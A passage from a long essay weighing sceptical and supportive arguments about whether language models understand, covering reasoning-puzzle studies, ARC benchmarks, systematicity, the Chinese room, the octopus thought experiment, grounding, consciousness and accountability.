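According to AInauten's news summary *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on Stochastic Parrots*, Bender told *IEEE Spectrum* that "stochastic parrots" only ever referred to language models that generate text, not to AI in general. The 2021 paper was about language models, so this doesn't look like a retreat. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) openly change the question from whether the models work to "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". People can debate that question on its merits, but an answer to it would not vindicate any earlier prediction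 about what models can't do.

### Puzzles with more and more steps

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles to test models that write out their reasoning. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

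Within days, Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the model Claude Opus as a co-author. It objected that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to produce the moves. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun partly as a joke and contained errors, but the point about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

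A rough calculation shows how far the other explanations can go. It assumes that a move takes ten tokens to write, that the limit is 64,000 tokens, and that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

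On these assumptions, the limit matters only with 13 or more discs, and the models were already failing at around ten. But a small, constant error rate would make accuracy fall steeply without any change in the model's ability, so the fall alone is poor evidence of a barrier. The drop in the amount of reasoning is better evidence, because a constant error rate doesn't explain it. The program is weak evidence in the models' favour, since textbooks have printed solutions to the Tower of Hanoi for decades.

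For *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the work. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the researchers removed the impossible versions of that puzzle. A general barrier to long solutions should have affected both puzzles, so these results support a narrower claim about the Tower of Hanoi and the models of early 2025.

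### Tests published before the results

The computer scientist François Chollet took more care to set criteria in advance. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, Chollet expected training larger models on more text to help very little.

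This was right for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. OpenAI had trained it partly on ARC's public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were new to it. Chollet called this a real advance and attributed it to the way o3 searches through possible lines of reasoning before it answers. That explanation came after the result and left the claim about plain language models intact, so by itself it deserved little credit.

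But Chollet's group also forecast that o3 would score below 30% on a second set of puzzles, then in preparation. When the puzzles came out in March 2025, o3 scored about 3%, while at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. This was a progressive step in Lakatos's sense, because the revised theory made a new prediction that came true. By December 2025, though, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50% on the second set. A third set, released in 2026, uses small games without instructions. Leading models at first scored close to zero on it, but those scores predate the strongest models of late 2026.

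A low score on a new set is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because the designers choose puzzles that existing systems do badly on. How fast scores rise afterwards is more informative. Chollet has also said he would stop when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Few sceptics have published such a clear condition for giving up, but it is demanding, because a single odd kind of puzzle would keep it from being met.

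### Does understanding one sentence guarantee understanding another?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument about neural networks. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and called this systematicity. A system that builds sentences from symbols has it by default, because the same parts and the same rule produce both sentences. A neural network might learn one without the other, so they argued that networks don't explain why human minds are systematic.

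In 2023 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met this challenge. They trained a small transformer on many invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. One operation repeats a disc three times, another puts copies of one disc on both sides of another, and a third swaps the order of two sequences. In ordinary words, "red surround blue after blue thrice" means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network had to work out a new language from a few examples and then interpret a longer phrase.

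Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network on 100 other phrases. It got 51 of them right however they assigned the words to colours, and 25 wrong every time. It failed in some odd ways:

- It gave the intended answer to phrases of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice" only 46% of the time, although it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice". Accepting a second possible reading raises this to 70%.
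- Its accuracy on these phrases was 62% when green was the colour it had never seen combined with an operation, but 16% when that colour was yellow.
- It could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times, as in its training, but not once or nine times.
- When the researchers left rules with an output of four discs out of the training, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although it had seen shorter and longer outputs.

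These results are strong evidence that Lake and Baroni announced success too early. They had also tested people, but only on a few phrases, so it isn't certain that people would do better on the new ones. But it would be surprising if people couldn't learn "four times" after seeing "three times" and "five times".

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that perfect answers would not have been enough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematicity. A network that listed every sentence of a tiny language could behave systematically, but nothing would explain why the list was complete. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted in 1988 that networks could implement a symbolic system, so this requirement wasn't invented later to exclude a successful network. But it means their challenge doesn't predict any particular failure in a large language model.

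Goodale and Mascarenhas go too far when they conclude that current networks of a general design don't behave systematically, because their experiments cover only one small network and its variants. They mention that GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 is from 2023. The phrases from their experiments would make a good test of a leading 2026 model, especially if the test also checked whether the model's accuracy depends on which colour is new.

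### Claims that came true later

People who expect a lot from language models have protected their theories too. One of Marcus's prompts described someone who leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and ended "My keys are now". The newer GPT-3 put the keys in a purse. Alexander reasonably argued that the word "now" suggests the keys have moved, and tested this by rewording the prompt. GPT-3 answered the first new version by saying the keys would be gone. It answered the second, a direct question, correctly. But if a model has a one in two chance of being right with each wording, someone who tries four wordings will get at least one right answer 94% of the time. Testers should choose the wordings beforehand and report all the results.

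People who believe that language models understand have also treated a good score on one test as general understanding. Bender and Koller quote a description of BERT as a model that "understands sentence relationships". But BERT exploited clue words, and its judgments of whether one sentence follows from another depended partly on whether the two shared words. That shortcut would accept "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer". In 2019 other researchers wrote questions on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT scored well below chance. This is worse for the claim than a score at chance, because it suggests that BERT was consistently following a wrong rule.

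Gelman (2026), in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, describes another pattern, in which a company claims an ability its system doesn't have, and a year later the system has it, or something like it. Gelman, a statistician, contrasts this with the Hyperloop and the blood-testing company Theranos, where the promises didn't later come true.

His main example is a conversation with OpenAI's o1 about a new kind of chess. The knights and bishops swap places, and each moves the way the other used to, so only the names of the pieces have changed. The model described a game with a new layer of complexity. An economist, Gary Smith, asked a chatbot about noughts and crosses on a board turned by 90 degrees, and it said that turning the board to the left would be harder for experts. One of Gelman's readers reported that GPT-5.2 immediately identified the chess game as ordinary chess with renamed pieces.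 Another found that the fast version of Gemini 3 failed, while the version that reasons before answering recognised its mistake. That reader pointed out that the puzzle was already on the internet, so the models might have seen the answer. Testing them on a newly invented disguise of another game would avoid this problem.

The later success doesn't make the first announcement true. A hospital that bought the system in the first year got one that didn't work. A company deserves credit for correctly predicting that its system will do something within a year, but not for claiming a year too early that it already does. People are also more likely to remember announcements that came true, so a fair assessment would check every claim a company made in a given year.

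### What the proofs of 2026 contradict

The mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest evidence for sceptics to explain. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and a computer has checked the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

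These results refute the claim that such systems can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written, because nobody had written the answers. They also count heavily against the view that success always collapses on problems unlike those in the training text. A defender of these views can say that the methods were familiar even if the results were new. In a dispute of this kind about Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But human mathematicians also build on other people's methods, so a familiar method doesn't show that a system lacks understanding.

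The proofs don't refute Bender and Koller's argument about pure language models, because developers trained these systems on much more than text prediction. GPT-3's sums are better evidence against that argument, although they are far less impressive. The proofs also provide little evidence about any single model working alone, because thousands of agents produced the Navier–Stokes result together.

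They also don't show that the systems are reliable. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof. If 10,000 agents try independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 99.995%), and a computer can pick out the proof that works. A hospital has no comparable program for picking the right diagnosis out of 10,000 attempts. Marcus's claim that language models are unreliable about the physical and social world therefore needs a different test. He had also exempted models combined with symbolic systems, so a success that depended on a proof checker might not contradict him.

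Harry Collins's view that language models can't make a genuine scientific discovery also hasn't been refuted. But he made his exception for mathematics after the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the view's compatibility with that announcement isn't evidence for it. He could turn the view into a prediction by naming open questions in biology or physics that he thinks no AI system will answer by a certain date, and by saying who should judge whether an answer needed the new language that he thinks discovery requires.

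## Is there a part of understanding that no test can reach?

Some sceptics think a machine could pass every test of understanding and still understand nothing, because tests detect only what usually goes with understanding. They disagree about what such a machine would lack. Some say its words have no connection with things in the world, some say it has no conscious experience, and others say nobody can hold it accountable for what it says. Some versions of these claims are testable because they imply that the machine will eventually fail at something.

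### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The programs could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) argued against this by imagining himself doing the computer's job by hand.

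Searle knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English, which specifies the symbols he should send out when certain symbols come in. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. To the people outside, these symbols are stories and questions, and the rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's. Here is the argument, adapted slightly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*:

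1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then there could be a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program by following the rulebook.
3. He would not come to understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's explanation is that programs respond only to the shapes of symbols, and shapes alone don't give symbols a meaning.

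Ned Block's conversation machine, which stores all its replies in advance, is a counterexample only to the claim that good answers are enough for understanding. Searle's conclusion is much broader, because his rulebook can contain any program. He could calculate every activation of the Othello model by hand, including its record of the board, without learning that the calculations had anything to do with a game. If his argument succeeds, neither the right abilities nor the right algorithm is enough for understanding.

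Searle accepts that machines can understand. He calls the brain a machine, and allows that an artificial one might understand if it had the same causal powers, perhaps with a different chemistry. He even allows that a digital computer could understand, though not solely because of its program. To conclude from his argument that ChatGPT understands nothing, one must therefore also claim that computer chips lack whatever in the brain produces understanding.

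### Who, if anyone, understands Chinese?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. *Does AI Understand the World?* compares this to a brain, in which no single neuron understands machine learning but all the neurons together may.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". Some philosophers reply that his head would then contain two minds. David Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would come from the program's database, not from Searle's height or memories. So if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, and his failure to understand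 them doesn't show that nobody does.

Searle objected that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that it gives good answers, and that whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. That's a fair objection to anyone who says the second mind must exist. But Searle has to show that it doesn't exist, and for that he relies mostly on how absurd it seems that a man and some bits of paper could jointly understand Chinese.

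This impression may be unreliable, because the system is so hard to picture. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who did one per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. The comparison suggests that we shouldn't put much trust in our sense that the room doesn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't show that the room does understand it.

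In the robot reply, critics accept that the room doesn't understand, but propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can connect words with things. Searle pointed out that they thereby concede that running a program isn't enough. He also thought the robot would understand no more than the room. If he did the computer's job inside the robot, the camera would just send him more symbols, and some of the symbols he sent back would move the arms without his knowing it. Jerry Fodor answered that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and things. Another kind might work, though he admitted that nobody knew which.

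Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, argues that language models have finished off Searle's argument because they do represent meanings. He gives a simplified example in which two numbers stand for how deadly and how fast an animal is:

rattlesnake = (8, 3), scorpion = (5, 2), tiger = (10, 10)

The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, which matches their similarity in these two respects. Real models use thousands of numbers per word. As Wright says, such a system has more than rules for matching shapes, but Searle could do these calculations in the room too, without knowing they were about animals. Wright also mentions that newer models can recognise an apple through a phone's camera, but Searle would answer this as he answered the robot reply.

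### Is there any test for what Searle has in mind?

A tester could show that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese by asking him in English what one of the symbols means, but everyone already accepts that he doesn't. This wouldn't show that the whole system lacks understanding, because the system could explain the same symbol in Chinese. Searle stipulated that the system's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument doesn't predict any failure.

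Searle thought it was an empirical question which physical systems have the causal powers needed for understanding, and compared it to whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. But a chemist can check for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar or oxygen a plant produces. Searle identified nothing comparable to measure for understanding, except behaviour, which he considered insufficient.

Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. You would go on talking exactly as before, but if chips lack the right powers, you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you said. No observer could tell when this happened. This outcome is logically consistent, but it shows that the remaining disagreement is about a fact that observation can't currently settle.

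### The octopus and the coconut catapult

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It manages small talk well enough. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to respond that way to messages about ropes and nails. A finds the reply meaningful only because A assumes the sender meant something by it. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

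Searle assumed that a system could answer perfectly without understanding. Bender and Koller, by contrast, argue that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which is a claim about observable behaviour. (Their prediction that no such system would learn to add three and five turned out to be wrong.)

The octopus in the story lacks contact with the world, but it has also read very little, so either could explain its failure. It has seen only two people's messages, and nothing like the engineering manuals and physics textbooks in a language model's training data. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a series of models on more and more text, with no pictures or human feedback, and asking each for advice about newly invented devices. They would then build the devices and test the advice. If learning from text alone sets a limit, the models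 should stop improving well below the level of people who have handled similar objects. If the models catch up, the octopus probably failed because it had read too little.

Bender later said of chatbots that "the understanding is all on our end" (quoted in Fair Observer's *Outside The Box*). Someone can hold this view however good a model's advice is, if they define meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate and deny that the model has intentions. The dispute is then partly about how to use the word "meaning" and partly about whether models have intentions, which would need separate tests.

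### Words that reach the world through other people

Some philosophers think that a word gets its meaning from its history. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The label is about strawberries because people chose pictures of strawberries as the training examples for that class. Similarly, we can talk about Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects us to people who met him.

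A language model is connected to Napoleon in much the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that this connection is enough for knowledge. Existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge just as well as direct experience can. People have written down a great deal of what they know, and most of what anyone knows about Napoleon comes from reading.

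Critics answer that a person who reads about Napoleon already knows from experience what horses, hats and cold weather are. Bender and Koller mention the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's argument that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition would lead only to more unknown words. On this view, a model needs its own contact with things, through senses or actions, and can't rely on someone else's. Other critics say it must intend to communicate.

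The reply about human authors also doesn't establish understanding. The octopus's word "coconut" is causally connected to real coconuts through A and B, and the symbols in Searle's room are connected to real hamburgers through the people who wrote the rules. Such a connection may explain what a word refers to, but a person can repeat an overheard technical term without understanding it.

If only a system's history determines whether it understands, testing the system is useless. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Many people would say that it understands the first Alex and not the second, though it would treat both equally well. Anyone can check the records to find out which Alex the system has met, so the only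 question left is whether to call this difference in history a difference in understanding.

Contact with the world may also matter because it teaches things that text doesn't. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same text, giving one of them pictures as well, and asking both written questions about how objects look and fit together. Some evidence already suggests that losing that contact harms models. Chen and colleagues cite work on "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models deteriorate irreversibly.

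*What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?* (Mawhorter, 2026) takes a middle position. A parrot can have a real conversation about crackers, because it knows what they are, but with luck and training it could also recite good investment advice without any idea of what stocks are. Mawhorter thinks language models may connect some words with the world, but loosely and in an alien way. When the connection fails, in Mawhorter's view, they bluff where a competent person would ask what was meant. One test would be to give models and people the same requests, each missing a crucial detail, and count how often each group asks for it.

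Mawhorter adds that a model that did ask would only be imitating confusion, and that the answer couldn't really make anything clear to it. A tester can check the second claim too if "make clear" means that the model then does the task correctly, but not if it means something that correct work could never show.

### Does understanding need experience?

By 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness, though the word appears only once, in passing, in the main text of his 1980 paper. Whether a test can detect consciousness depends on the kind of consciousness. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) uses Ned Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Phenomenal consciousness is what it feels like to be someone.

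A tester can look for access consciousness by giving a system a fact during one task and checking whether it can report the fact, reason with it and use it in a different task. But there is no widely accepted way to measure phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers discuss zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like us but feel nothing. If understanding requires feeling, zombies don't understand English, although no conversation would reveal this.

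The best cases for thinking that understanding requires experience concern emotions. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. It also seems plausible that you need some sense of what grief feels like to understand someone's grief fully. Chen and colleagues suggest that in such cases experience may cause understanding without being part of it, because feeling love might be the only way to form an accurate idea of love.

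This causal version does predict a difference. Researchers could ask recently bereaved people detailed questions about what they found unexpectedly hard or easy, and then ask three groups to predict the answers: other bereaved people, people who have never lost anyone close, and language models. If only experience can teach these things, the first group should do clearly better than the other two. If the models did as well as the first group, experience would not be the only way to learn what the questions test. A defender could still say that the models don't know what grief is like, but that would be a claim about the feeling itself, not about anything it helps people do.

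The feeling of understanding is different from understanding itself, and a poor guide to it. People often feel that they understand something, then find that they don't when they try to explain it. So the feeling isn't sufficient for understanding, though some kind of experience may still be necessary.

Whether any AI system has experiences is also in dispute. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, thinks it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the possibility. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, thinks that AI can never be conscious, because software can be copied, reset and repeated endlessly, while living things change irreversibly. More evidence that software can be copied wouldn't settle this, because everyone already agrees that it can. Berg and Belrose disagree about what copying implies, and there is no agreed measure of experience to decide between them. If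 a system can suffer, that matters a great deal, whether or not we say that it understands.

### Answering for what one says

Another view is that understanding is partly a social position. When a solicitor tells a tenant that the landlord must pay for a repair, the solicitor has to be able to defend the advice, withdraw it if it is wrong, and accept the consequences. The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that asserting something means taking on such commitments, including a commitment to whatever follows from it. A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things takes on no such commitments, because it can't tell what its remark implies or rules out.

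Part of this requirement concerns what a speaker can do. A tester could ask a model who pays for a repair, ask for its reasons, and then point to a clause it overlooked. The model should withdraw its answer and anything else it had concluded from that answer. In other conversations, the tester would raise objections that sound good but are wrong, and the model should keep its answer. A model that accepts every objection, or rejects every one, isn't keeping track of its reasons. People should take the same test, since many also give in to a confident critic.

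The rest of the requirement is about how other people treat the speaker. A chatbot can't lose its licence or its reputation, and a tenant who gets bad advice has to complain to the company. But if understanding depended on this, a law that held chatbots liable could make them all understand English without changing any of their answers. We also say that toddlers understand some of what they hear long before anyone holds them responsible for what they say.

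Responsibility seems to depend on understanding, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a giant robot that destroys much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside it following his rulebook. We wouldn't find him guilty, because he has no idea what the robot is doing. Having the social standing to be held responsible therefore looks like a poor requirement for understanding, though it may be an excellent one for giving legal advice. Disagreements about this requirement are usually about values, specifically which decisions we should leave to something that nobody can hold to account.

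### Should we drop the requirements that make no difference?

Masley and Wright would both set phenomenal consciousness aside when asking whether AI understands. In the Nonzero essay, Wright proposes instead that a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way a human brain does when a person understands. He says that anyone who insists understanding requires experience holds a view that can't be refuted, because we can't know whether computers have experiences.

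Masley argues that the choice of word has practical effects, because people who deny that AI can "really think" often go on to conclude that it will never discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so can't be very dangerous. This is a good reason to object to how people use the consciousness requirement. If a conscious system and an unconscious one could behave identically, no behavioural test could distinguish them, and a sceptic can't use the absence of consciousness to predict that a model will fail at anything.

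Masley also compares "understand" to "lift", a word that people once used only for humans and animals and now use for forklifts without objection. The comparison works for people who care only about the result. Masley's guess that serious people in 1960 would have said at once that today's models understand is less convincing. First reactions are poor evidence, since people in the 1960s also confided in Weizenbaum's program, which only looked for key words. Nobody can check Wright's definition in detail, because scientists know too little about how brains understand. Its use of "broadly" also leaves room to count almost any similarity.

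Searle would say that both of them have changed the subject. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a definition that doesn't account for this is wrong, however convenient. He also distinguished how we know that other people understand from what we mean when we say they do. We rely on their behaviour as evidence, but we may mean something more than behaviour, and a definition chosen because it is easy to test could leave that out.

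People also sometimes care about the extra ingredient for its own sake. Chen and colleagues describe an "artificial empathy paradox", in which comforting words lose their value once the recipient learns that a machine produced them. The words may be exactly what a good friend would have written, but someone who is grieving may still want a listener who knows what loss feels like, and it would be wrong to tell them that they are confused about the definition of "understand". A company that advertises a chatbot as a companion that "understands you" is likely to give such a person the impression that the chatbot feels something. If the company has shown only that the chatbot gives suitable replies, it should say that instead.
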